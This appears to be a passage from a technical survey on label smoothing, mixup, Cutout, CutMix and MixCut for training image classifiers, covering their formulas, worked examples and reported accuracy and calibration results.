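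FeDLaS, by Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, sets the smoothing strength for each picture separately. A fixed ε can only push confidence down, even on pictures where the network is underconfident. Their formula for picture $i$ is

$$\varepsilon_i = 2\varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta\,\psi_i\,\gamma_i), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ measures the size of the image's feature vector relative to a running average, and β scales its effect. The sign $\psi_i$ is +1 when the method classifies the network as overconfident on the image and −1 when it classifies it as underconfident. The smoothing strength stays between 0 and 2ε. With ε = 0.1 and $\beta\gamma_i = 1$, it is 0.146 for an overconfident prediction and 0.054 for an underconfident one.

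Bahavan and colleagues use the size of the feature vector because softmax confidence clusters near 1 during training, which hides differences between images. Easy digits produce strong activations and a large vector, while poor-quality ones produce a small vector even when softmax confidence is close to 1. No gradient flows through the formula for $\varepsilon_i$, so the network cannot lower its loss by resizing its features to change $\varepsilon_i$. They report lower calibration error than recent alternatives, while maintaining accuracy, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and two datasets of closely related classes.

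*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) keeps the hard labels and adds a penalty when the network gives different predictions for similar pictures. After an initial period of training, the method, NeSCal, finds each training example's ten nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. It then penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the example's output and those of its neighbours. The penalty fades over the rest of training.

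They keep hard labels to avoid the bias that Lienen and Hüllermeier objected to. The neighbour penalty is low whenever predictions for neighbouring examples agree, even if they are wrong, so it needs to be paired with an unbiased loss. With smoothed labels, the penalty could spread a shared bias from one example to the next.

The method can only remove errors that differ between neighbours. Suppose two similar pictures each have an 80% chance of being classified correctly, and the network's confidence is 0.95 on one and 0.85 on the other. Averaging makes both 0.90 and cuts the sum of squared errors from 0.025 to 0.020, but both predictions are still overconfident by 0.10. The results follow the same pattern. On all eleven main benchmarks, NeSCal had a better log-likelihood than plain cross-entropy, meaning it gave the correct labels more probability. Its calibration error before temperature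 scaling was less competitive. Once temperature scaling had removed the shared overconfidence, NeSCal had the best log-likelihood of all the training methods compared, including label smoothing, in seven of eight image and tabular settings. On text its gains were smaller, and other methods did better.

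## Mixup

Label smoothing changes the target and leaves the picture alone. Mixup changes both. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define it with two equations:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two training pictures, written as lists of pixel values, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their hard labels. The same mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, applies to the pixels and the labels.

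### The training step

Each step of training works on a small batch of pictures:

1. Draw λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Zhang and colleagues' code draws one value for the whole batch.
2. Shuffle a copy of the batch, and pair each picture with the one in the same position in the copy.
3. Average the pixels and the labels of each pair, using the weights λ and 1 − λ.
4. Compute the cross-entropy between the averaged label and the network's output for the averaged picture, then update the network as usual.

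Suppose λ = 0.7, the first picture is a cat, the second is a dog, and the only other class is horse. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 170. The target becomes 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0 for horse. If the network outputs 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the loss is

$$L = -0.7\ln 0.80 - 0.3\ln 0.15 \approx 0.725$$

The slope of the loss for each logit is still the output minus the target, which is +0.10 for cat, −0.15 for dog and +0.05 for horse. Gradient descent therefore lowers the cat logit, although the picture is mostly cat, and raises the dog logit. The loss is lowest when the cat logit is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above the dog logit. Horse has a target of zero, so on this example the loss keeps falling as its logit drops. Label smoothing gives every class a nonzero target, so the best gap between any two logits is finite.

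The loss in this example cannot fall below 0.611, the entropy of the target. If both pictures show cats, the target is an ordinary hard label and the loss can approach zero. With ten equally common classes and λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss over all pairs cannot fall below 0.45. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) points out that a network is near the optimum only when its mixup loss is near this kind of lower bound, not zero.

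### Vicinal risk minimisation

Zhang and colleagues present mixup as a form of vicinal risk minimisation, which trains on a cloud of examples around each training point. The principle predates mixup by many years. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replace each training input $x_i$ with a probability distribution $P_i$ centred on it, and keep the label $y_i$ fixed throughout the cloud:

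$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell(f(x), y_i)\,dP_i(x)$$

If every cloud shrinks to a point, this is the ordinary average loss. If the clouds are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the model is linear with weights $w$, and the loss is squared error, the integral equals the ordinary loss plus $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$. The added term is the same penalty as weight decay, so training on noisy copies of the data is equivalent to using weight decay in this case.

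Mixup uses a different cloud. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, write its loss as an average over all pairs of examples:

$$R_{\text{mix}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{i,\,j,\,\lambda}\big[\ell(f(\tilde{x}),\, \tilde{y})\big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the mixed image and label defined above, $i$ and $j$ are each drawn uniformly from the training set, and $\lambda$ follows the Beta distribution.

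*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes the cloud around a training picture under mixup as a set of straight lines from that picture to every other training picture, with the label changing along each line. The cloud's shape therefore depends on the rest of the training set. For example, adding one horse picture adds a line to the cloud around every cat picture.

Mixup training samples only a small fraction of the lines between pairs of pictures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, which form about 1.25 billion pairs, but 200 passes through the data produce only 10 million mixtures. In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculate that random pairing matches a picture with itself, leaving it unmixed, only about once per pass.

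Zhang and colleagues argue that mixup reduces erratic predictions between training examples by encouraging the network's output to change linearly from one example to another. The boundary between classes can still curve. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a small network on two crescents of points, one per class. Ordinary training separated the crescents almost entirely by horizontal position, while mixup produced a boundary that followed their curve. They also prove that mixup and ordinary training very probably find the same boundary when a linear classifier is trained on random Gaussian data with far more dimensions than examples.

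### How α sets the strength

The density of the Beta(α, α) distribution at λ is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. It is symmetric around one half, so both images in a pair get the same weight on average. The density is concentrated near 0 and 1 when α is below 1, flat when α = 1, and highest at one half when α is above 1. As α approaches zero, mixup reduces to ordinary training.

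| α | Mixtures with over 90% of one picture | Mixtures between 40:60 and 60:40 | Average target entropy, two different classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 67% | 6% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 63% | 0.67 |

At α = 0.2, about 42% of mixtures contain more than 99% of one picture, and most people would not notice the other. At α = 10, nearly every training picture is visibly a blend of two.

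The best value of α depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped on ImageNet and that large values made the network underfit. *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) reports that accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 55.5% without mixup, 56.5% at α = 0.2 and 44.2% at α = 2. On CIFAR-10, however, varying α between 0.5 and 2 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Pinto and colleagues argue that small values work better because an even blend of two pictures looks unlike any picture the network is tested on. Their variant, RegMixup, adds the ordinary loss on unmixed pictures and works best with α at 10 or 20.

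### Softening that depends on the picture

The entropy of mixup's target depends on λ, while label smoothing gives every picture a target with the same entropy.

| Target | Largest probability | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixup, λ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
| Mixup, λ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| Mixup, λ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| Mixup, λ = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| Mixup, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1, ten classes | 0.91 | 0.500 |
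| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1, 1,000 classes | 0.90 | 1.015 |

Entropy alone is a poor guide to how much a target lowers the probability of the leading class. An 80:20 mixture has the same entropy as a smoothed label with ten classes, but mixup gives the whole 0.20 to one other class, while smoothing gives 0.01 to each of the other nine and leaves 0.91 on the correct class. With 1,000 classes, the smoothed target still gives the correct class 0.90, yet it has more entropy than any mixture of two images can reach, since the maximum for two classes is ln 2, or 0.693.

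More importantly, mixup matches the softening to the image, whereas label smoothing, as Zhang and colleagues note, softens the target regardless of what is in the picture. In mixup, an image that is almost all cat gets a nearly hard label and an even blend of two classes gets an evenly split label, so the network can learn to be less confident when it sees signs of a second class.

Mixup also contains some label smoothing. Carratino and colleagues look at each mixture from the side of the picture with the larger share, whose average weight is $\bar\theta$. Averaged over all partners and mixing weights, its target is

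$$\bar\theta\,y_i + (1-\bar\theta)\,\bar y$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label in the training set. If all classes are equally common, $\bar y$ is the uniform distribution, and this is exactly label smoothing with ε = 1 − $\bar\theta$. The equivalent ε works out at about 0.10 for α = 0.2, 0.25 for α = 1 and 0.41 for α = 10. So mixup with α = 0.2 softens labels about as much on average as standard label smoothing does, but it concentrates the softening on the most blended pictures. The pixels shrink towards their average in the same way. Carratino and colleagues therefore suggest applying the same shrinkage to test pictures, and they report that this improves both accuracy and calibration.

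Mixup's target, like that of label smoothing, does not reflect how hard the original pictures were to recognise.

### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested mixup on ordinary test images. They set α to 0.2 for the ImageNet networks below and to 1 for CIFAR. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Data and network | Error, ordinary training | Error, mixup |
| --- | --- | --- |
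| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 epochs | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101, 200 epochs | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 19.4% | 17.5% |

Mixup improved the ResNet-50 only slightly with 90 epochs of training but by 1.5 points with 200, while ordinary training gained nothing from the extra epochs. Larger networks tended to benefit more. On spoken commands, mixup with α = 0.2 cut the error of VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of LeNet, a much smaller network, from 10.3% to 11.3%. This fits the idea that mixup makes the training task harder, which helps only networks with spare capacity.

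Another experiment replaced some of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones and left the test labels intact. The table shows the test error at the end of training, with the best settings found for each method.

| Share of labels replaced | Ordinary training | Dropout | Mixup | Mixup and dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 16.6% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 44.6% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
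| 80% | 73.9% | 35.1% | 30.9% | 24.8% |

Networks trained the ordinary way memorised the random labels, with an error below 1% on them. The mixup networks had an error of about 86% on the same labels, close to the 90% expected from a network that has learned nothing from them. A wrong label is harder to memorise when its image is mixed with a different image, at a different weight, each time it appears. The best mixup settings here were α = 8 and α = 32, far above the values that worked on ImageNet.

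Zhang and colleagues also changed one component at a time, using a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They ran each version with two strengths of weight decay, and they tried several values of ε for the versions with label smoothing. The table gives the lowest error for each version.

| What training changes | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.18% |
| Labels only, by label smoothing | 5.02% |
| Pictures only, with the hard label of the larger share | 5.17% |
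| Pictures by mixing, labels by label smoothing | 4.98% |
| Pictures and labels by mixing, near neighbours only | 4.98% |
| Pictures and labels by mixing, random pairs (mixup) | 4.24% |

Blending images without blending their labels gave almost no benefit, and adding label smoothing to the blended images recovered only a fifth of mixup's gain. This suggests that the benefit depends on labels that match the mixture. The comparison covers one network, one dataset and uncorrupted test images, so it does not show whether the same holds under distribution shift.

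### Manifold mixup

Manifold mixup, by Verma and colleagues, mixes a network's internal features as well as the input pixels. At each training step, it picks a layer at random, possibly the input itself, and runs two batches of images through the network up to that layer. It mixes their features and labels as in mixup, then sends the mixed features through the remaining layers. On CIFAR-10, a PreAct ResNet-18 had an error of 4.83% with ordinary training, 3.82% with mixup and 2.95% with manifold mixup.

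Zhang and colleagues had tried mixing at a fixed internal layer and found that mixing at deeper layers gave worse results than mixing the inputs. One difference is that Verma and colleagues choose the layer at random. They also show that the layers before the mixing point need to adapt to the mixing. When they blocked those layers from learning from the mixed examples, the error rose to 4.33%. When the early layers can learn from these examples, they can rearrange the features so that blends of two classes stay separate from other classes.

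### When the mixed label is wrong

A classifier might sort shirts into small, medium and large by chest width, with a training set of one shirt per size, at 90, 100 and 110 cm. Mixup with λ = 0.5 averages the small and large shirts, giving a width of 100 cm and a target of half small, half large. But a 100 cm shirt is a medium, and the target gives medium zero probability.

The harm depends on how often this happens. If α is so large that λ is always close to one half, three of the nine equally likely ordered pairs produce a mixed example at 100 cm. Medium paired with itself gives the correct label, while small paired with large, in either order, gives a label split between small and large. The best output at 100 cm is then one third for each class, whereas ordinary training would give medium a probability of 1.

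If the two outer points share a class, that class has twice the weight of the correct class at the middle point. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a network on this case, with points at 0, 1 and 2 and only the middle one in a different class. At α = 1 the network gave the wrong class a probability of 0.156 at the middle point, so it classified that point correctly. The probability rose to 0.603 at α = 32 and 0.650 at α = 128, close to the predicted two thirds.

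Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, named this problem manifold intrusion. The manifold is the set of valid inputs, and a mixture intrudes when it coincides with a real example that has a different label. In their example, a handwritten 1 averaged with a 5 can look like an 8. They found that mixup with its default α raised the error on four of eight datasets, including a version of CIFAR-100 cut to a fifth of its size, where the error rose from 28.5% to 29.4%. They attributed much of this to intrusion. Their remedy, AdaMixUp, learns a range of safe mixing weights for each pair and beat both mixup and ordinary training on all eight datasets.

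Chidambaram and colleagues dispute that explanation for standard image benchmarks. With α = 1,024, which makes almost every mixture an even blend, their networks still fitted the original training pictures of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to within one percentage point of ordinary training. They also measured how close mixtures came to pictures of a third class and found them far enough apart for a deep network to fit both. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) made a similar measurement in a network's feature space on CIFAR-100. The distances were almost the same for five kinds of mixup, probably because real pictures fill so little of the space that mixtures usually fall in empty parts of it. An average distance could still hide a few mixtures that fall too close to a third class, but the results suggest that these are rare in photographs.

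When data have few dimensions, there is less empty space between classes, so a mixed point is more likely to land among examples of another class. *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) lists five small real datasets on which mixup was 7.6 to 12.4 points less accurate than ordinary training, though these were chosen to illustrate the failure. Its method estimates how likely each class is to produce the mixed point and relabels the point accordingly, so it would label the average of a small shirt and a large one as a medium. Mixed labels can also be wrong for text. *inversedMixup* (2026) turned blended sentence representations back into sentences and had a language model judge whether the mixed labels suited them. Mismatches were more common when the blend was more even.

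A mixed label can also be wrong when the blended picture doesn't look like a third class. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed 81 people blended CIFAR-10 pictures, told them which two classes each contained, and asked them to judge the proportions. The typical answer for an even blend was close to 50:50, but answers varied widely from picture to picture. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. As λ varied across its full range, their answers followed an S-shaped curve rather than the straight line mixup uses to set its labels.

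## CutMix and MixCut

Mixup blends two pictures at every pixel, which leaves both looking faint. CutMix divides the frame between them, so each pixel comes from only one picture. CutMix developed from Cutout, a simpler method that hides part of a picture and leaves the label unchanged. MixCut is closer to mixup followed by Cutout than to CutMix.

### Cutout

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, place a square of zeros at a random position in each training image. They first shift the pixel values to average zero, so the square has roughly the average colour of the dataset. The label stays hard, so a cat with its head hidden still has a target of 1 for "cat".

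Objects in photographs are often partly hidden, and a network that recognises cats mainly by their ears may fail when the ears are covered. Cutout masks a square of the training image, which makes the network use the rest of the picture. Removing scattered pixels would do much less, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. An early version placed the square over the region that activated the network most strongly, but random placement worked just as well.

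The size of the square matters more than its shape. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and the best side length was 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy declined with larger squares, eventually falling below that of a network trained without Cutout. DeVries and Taylor suggest that telling similar classes apart depends on small details, which a large square is more likely to hide.

The square's centre can fall anywhere in the picture, so part of the square may hang over the edge. Allowing this overhang was critical for good results, apparently because the network needs to train on some pictures that are nearly whole. A 16-pixel square covers a quarter of a CIFAR picture when it fits entirely inside, but only about 19% on average because of the overhang. Added to the usual crops and mirror images, Cutout reduced the error of a WideResNet from 3.87% to 3.08% on CIFAR-10 and from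 18.8% to 18.4% on CIFAR-100.

### How CutMix builds an example

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, object that an erased square wastes pixels the network could have learned from. They fill the hole with the same region of another training picture and adjust the label to match:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\,y_B$$

The mask $M$ is a grid the size of the picture, with 0 inside a box and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The mixed picture therefore shows picture B inside the box and picture A outside it.

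As in mixup, λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and Yun and colleagues set α to 1. For a picture of width $W$ and height $H$, the box measures

$$r_w = W\sqrt{1-\lambda}, \qquad r_h = H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$$

The square roots make the area of the box a fraction 1 − λ of the picture. The algorithm picks the centre of the box uniformly at random in the picture, trims any part that overhangs the edge, and then recalculates λ from the pixels actually pasted.

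For a cat picture of 224 × 224 pixels and λ = 0.75, each side of the box is √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 times the picture's side, or 112 pixels. The box therefore covers a quarter of the picture. If it fits inside the frame and the second picture shows a dog, the target is 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for dog. If the box's centre is 28 pixels from the left edge, trimming leaves a box 84 pixels wide and 112 high. The dog picture then fills 18.75% of the frame, and the target becomes 0.8125 for cat and 0.1875 for dog.

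When α = 1, trimming reduces the average share of the frame filled by the pasted picture from half to about 32%.

For a given λ, CutMix has the same target as mixup, but the pixels differ. Mixup shows the whole dog at a quarter of its normal strength, while CutMix shows part of the dog at full strength and hides part of the cat, so the network has to recognise the dog from a fragment. The theoretical study *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) uses a simplified version of CutMix in which an image is a set of patches and each source image's label weight is the fraction of patches it contributes.

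### Accuracy and localisation in the original experiments

Yun and colleagues trained all their ImageNet networks for 300 epochs because they found that Cutout, mixup and CutMix take longer to converge than ordinary training. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) says CutMix trains faster than Cutout because it leaves no pixels blank, but both methods make the task harder than it is in ordinary training. The table gives top-1 error, with α = 1 for mixup and CutMix. PyramidNet-200 is a large network that was among the best on CIFAR at the time.

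| Training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 | CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 23.68% | 21.87% | 16.45% | 3.85% |
| Cutout | 22.93% | 20.72% | 16.53% | 3.10% |
| Mixup | 22.58% | 20.52% | 15.63% | 3.09% |
| CutMix | 21.40% | 20.17% | 14.47% | 2.88% |

CutMix had the lowest error in every column. Its lead over mixup ranged from 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 to 1.2 points on both ResNet-50 and PyramidNet-200 (CIFAR-100). The figures are each method's best result at any point in training, so they all somewhat understate the error. The CIFAR-100 comparison may also put Cutout at a disadvantage, because Yun and colleagues used a 16×16-pixel square, twice the side length DeVries and Taylor chose for that dataset.

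Further runs on CIFAR-100 changed one part of CutMix at a time.

| Version of CutMix | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 14.47% |
| Box always 16 × 16 pixels | 14.97% |
| Label always half and half | 15.17% |
| Hard label of the picture with the larger area | 15.89% |
| Box usually near the centre | 15.95% |
| No CutMix | 16.45% |

Pasting with a hard label gave a little over a quarter of the full gain. Blending pictures under a hard label gave almost no gain in the comparable mixup experiment, so pasting itself seems to help, perhaps because it hides features as Cutout does. Splitting the label evenly regardless of area gave about two-thirds of the gain, which is surprisingly high given that the target can be half "dog" when the dog fills only a twentieth of the picture. Keeping the box near the centre removed three-quarters of the gain.

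The other main claim for CutMix concerns localisation, or finding where the object is in the picture. The networks learned from class labels alone, so Yun and colleagues located objects using a class activation map, which shows how much each region contributed to the predicted class. They kept the regions above 15% of the map's peak and drew the tightest box around the largest connected piece. An answer counted as correct if the class was right and the drawn box's overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered.

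| Training | Birds (CUB), ResNet-50 | Birds (CUB), VGG | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 49.41% | 37.12% | 46.30% | 42.73% |
| Mixup | 49.30% | 41.73% | 45.84% | 42.54% |
| Cutout | 52.78% | 44.83% | 46.69% | 43.13% |
| CutMix | 54.81% | 52.53% | 47.25% | 43.45% |

Yun and colleagues attribute mixup's weak results to its blended images, which are ambiguous and lead the network to rely on a few small, distinctive regions. Mixup slightly lowered localisation accuracy in three of the four pairings of dataset and network, but raised it by 4.6 points on the bird dataset with the VGG network.

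CutMix improves localization by a large margin on birds but by less than one point on ImageNet. An answer counts only when the class is also right, so better classification alone could explain the ImageNet gain. An object detection test gives separate support for the idea that CutMix helps networks locate objects. Yun and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them further to detect objects in Pascal VOC photographs, using Faster R-CNN. Mean average precision, where higher is better, was 75.6 with ordinary pre-training, 73.9 with mixup, 75.0 with Cutout and 76.7 with CutMix.

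These networks are now old, and training recipes have changed. In *TreemapMix*, Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026) trained four small vision transformers on ImageNet for 110 epochs, three times each. Compared with no augmentation, CutMix improved accuracy by 1.0 point on the smallest network (75.1% to 76.1%) and by 4.1 points on the largest (77.2% to 81.2%). It beat mixup by 0.4 to 0.5 points on the three larger networks and tied with it on the smallest, a smaller advantage than in the 2019 ResNet-50 results. On the smallest network, augmenting images one at a time, without mixing, did better than either method, at 77.9%.

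Better accuracy on familiar images has not carried over to every kind of altered image. Chun and colleagues found that CutMix helped ResNet-50 on partly occluded ImageNet images but not on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C.

### When the area gives the wrong label

The area rule assumes that a quarter of a dog picture contains a quarter of the evidence for "dog". But a patch of that size may contain only the lawn behind the dog, or it may contain the dog's whole face, which provides more than a quarter of the evidence.

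In *OA-CutMix*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) used SAM3, a model that outlines objects named in a text prompt, to mark the pixels belonging to the labelled object in each training picture. They then compared the area-based label weight with each picture's share of the object pixels still visible after mixing. On average the two differed by 21.5 percentage points, and their correlation was only 0.59. Area-based weights tend to overweight the class inside a small patch and the class outside a large one.

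In 17% of mixtures, one class received label weight although none of its object was visible. Nauen and colleagues call these ghost labels. Most of them, 13.3% of all mixtures, came from a patch that showed only background, and the absent class had an average weight of 15.3%. In the other 3.7%, the patch completely covered the first picture's object. These cases are worse because the hidden class had an average weight of 45.4%. For the smallest fifth of objects, a third of mixtures had a ghost label.

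All of this assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the object's pixels. Background can also be evidence, since open sea makes "ship" more likely than "lorry". But it can also be a spurious cue, as in the Waterbirds dataset.

### Object-aware labels

Object-aware CutMix, the correction that Nauen and colleagues propose, leaves the mixed picture exactly as it was and changes only the label:

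$$\lambda_{\text{oa}} = \frac{f_A}{f_A + f_B}$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_B$ measure how much of each object is visible. In absolute mode, they are counts of visible object pixels. In relative mode, each count is divided by the object's full size in its own picture, so that an object does not get more weight just for being large.

Suppose the cat in the earlier example covers 4,000 pixels, and the patch hides 1,000 of them. The dog covers 20,000 pixels, and 7,000 of them lie inside the patch.

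| Rule | Cat | Dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area (standard CutMix) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Absolute mode: 3,000 and 7,000 pixels visible | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Relative mode: 75% and 35% of each object visible | 0.68 | 0.32 |

If the patch had contained no part of the dog, both modes would have given "dog" a weight of zero.

The outlines need to be computed only once, before training. For Tiny-ImageNet this took about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor, less time than a single training run. SAM3 found no object in 1.6% of ImageNet pictures. Relative mode treats such a picture as entirely object, so if neither of the two pictures being mixed has an outline, the label is the same as in standard CutMix.

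Nauen and colleagues trained two sizes of ResNet and two of DeiT from scratch on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table averages results over the datasets and model sizes, and its object-aware row uses relative mode.

| Training | Accuracy, DeiT | Accuracy, ResNet | ECE, DeiT | ECE, ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mixing | 61.71% | 72.14% | 14.78% | 9.33% |
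| Mixup | 67.74% | 74.05% | 6.03% | 12.18% |
| CutMix | 74.02% | 75.27% | 8.75% | 9.08% |
| Object-aware CutMix | 75.92% | 76.28% | 3.96% | 4.76% |

Correcting the label added 1.9 points of accuracy for DeiT and 1.0 for ResNet, and roughly halved the calibration error. Absolute mode lowered the error further, to 3.27% and 4.27%. The accuracy gains over CutMix were largest on pictures with small objects, where area is most misleading. Some competing methods choose which region to paste by finding the most informative part of the picture during training. The best of them on ResNets, PuzzleMix, reached 76.23% accuracy, almost the same as object-aware CutMix, but took about 300 times as long to mix each batch.

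Calibration on the ImageNet subset is an exception to the averages. ResNets trained without mixing had an ECE of about 4%, and CutMix raised it to 13.3% for the smaller network and 11.8% for the larger. Relative mode reduced these to 7.0% and 5.0%, still worse than no mixing. All these tests used ordinary test images, so they don't show whether the better calibration would hold under a shift in the data.

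Nauen and colleagues conclude that accurate labels are enough to match methods that choose the patch more carefully, but one of their checks suggests that label accuracy is only part of the explanation. They gave each image the outline of an object from an image of another class, which should make the labels wrong again. On Tiny-ImageNet, in relative mode, the larger DeiT and the larger ResNet both kept about 60% of the gain over standard CutMix. The borrowed outlines may still carry general information, such as the fact that photographed objects tend to sit near the middle of the frame. The new rule also changes how often the labels are nearly hard, which could help on its own.

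Fine-tuning, where a network already trained on ImageNet learns a narrower task, produced more dramatic results, but they are harder to interpret. A ResNet-50 scored 86.0% on aircraft models with no mixing, 72.1% with CutMix and 87.3% with object-aware CutMix in absolute mode. But CutMix with its area-based labels unchanged scored 86.2% once the experimenters added a term to the loss that reduces competition between the two mixed classes, so wrong labels cannot be the whole reason for its poor result. On bird species, the same network scored only 9.4% with no mixing, against 81.7% for DeiT. This suggests that the training run failed, so the fine-tuning averages that include it are not much use.

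Bassam and colleagues address the same weakness with TreemapMix, which resizes several whole pictures to fit regions of different areas. One version uses the areas as probabilities, as CutMix does. The other makes the weaker assumption that a class with a larger region should rank above a class with a smaller one. Of the methods they compared on ImageNet, the ranking version had the highest accuracy on each of their four main networks, and the probability version had the lowest calibration error.

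### MixCut

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MixCut*, designed their method for recognising facial expressions, a task with relatively few training pictures. Its equations are

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot \big[\lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)\,x_B\big], \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\,y_B$$

The part in square brackets is mixup. The mask $M$ then sets a square of the blended picture to zero, as in Cutout. With λ = 0.7, blending a happy face with an angry one gives a target of 0.7 for happy and 0.3 for angry, whatever the square's size or position.

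Leaving the label unchanged makes some sense, because erasing the square removes the same area from both faces and the visible pixels are still 70% one face and 30% the other. But the erasure can remove much of the evidence for either expression while the target stays as confident as before. Yu and colleagues draw λ and the intended share of the picture to erase separately, each uniformly between 0 and 1. Since the square can overhang the edge, it removes about 32% of the picture on average, the same as the average CutMix patch. Occasionally it removes nearly all of both faces, and the targets are still 0.7 and 0.3. All the added uncertainty in MixCut's targets therefore comes from mixup. Yu and colleagues apply the method to half of the training examples and leave the others unmixed.

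MixCut's printed pseudo-code does not match these equations. It averages picture A with itself and the label of picture B with itself, so each picture stays unchanged but gets its random partner's label. A network trained only on such examples would learn almost nothing about expressions, so these are presumably misprints. The pseudo-code also omits the picture's width and height when it sets the size of the square, which would make the square at most one pixel wide before trimming. CutMix's printed pseudo-code has the same omission, although its equations are correct. The MixCut paper includes no code, so anyone reproducing the method should work from the equations.

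The experiments used two face datasets, Fer2013Plus and RAF-DB. Fer2013Plus has small greyscale images in eight classes, with 28,389 for training and 3,546 for testing. RAF-DB has seven classes, with 12,271 images for training and 3,068 for testing. The network was a modified VGG19, and each reported accuracy is the average of five runs.

| Training | Fer2013Plus | RAF-DB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.36% | 86.84% |
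| Cutout | 85.04% | 87.66% |
| Mixup | 85.27% | 87.23% |
| CutMix | 85.24% | 87.38% |
| MixCut | 85.63% | 87.88% |

MixCut scored highest on both datasets, beating the runner-up by 0.36 points on Fer2013Plus (about 13 test images) and 0.22 points on RAF-DB (about 7). The averages were published without a measure of variation between runs, so leads this small could be due to chance.

The methods also differed in more than how they mixed images. MixCut and CutMix altered half of the training examples, while Cutout and mixup altered all of them. When Yu and colleagues applied MixCut to every example, it scored 85.44% on Fer2013Plus, only 0.17 points above mixup. Cutout's square was always set to a quarter of the picture, while MixCut's varied in size. Fixing MixCut's square at a quarter lowered its score to 84.90%, below the other three methods. Some of MixCut's advantage may therefore come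 from leaving half the pictures intact and varying the size of the square, which Cutout could also do.

The closest earlier test suggests that combining Cutout with mixup helps slightly. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues got an error of 15.46% with the combination, compared with 15.63% for mixup alone and 14.47% for CutMix. They appear to have cut the holes before blending, so the hole in one picture showed only the other picture, whereas MixCut blends first and leaves the hole empty.

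Yu and colleagues' two experiments do not show out-of-distribution robustness, because the test faces come from the same collections as the training faces. They did not test corrupted pictures, a new collection of faces, calibration or the rejection of unfamiliar classes, and they leave other classification tasks to future work. No out-of-distribution test of MixCut appears to have been published by December 2026. Results for its two ingredients, mixup and Cutout, do not settle whether MixCut is robust, because Chun and colleagues found that mixup lowered the error on corrupted pictures while Cutout raised it.

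Because the names are similar, readers can easily mistake evidence about CutMix, which researchers have studied far more, for evidence about MixCut. Many training recipes also use the label "mixup + CutMix", which usually means switching between those two methods from one batch to the next, without erasing a square from the images.

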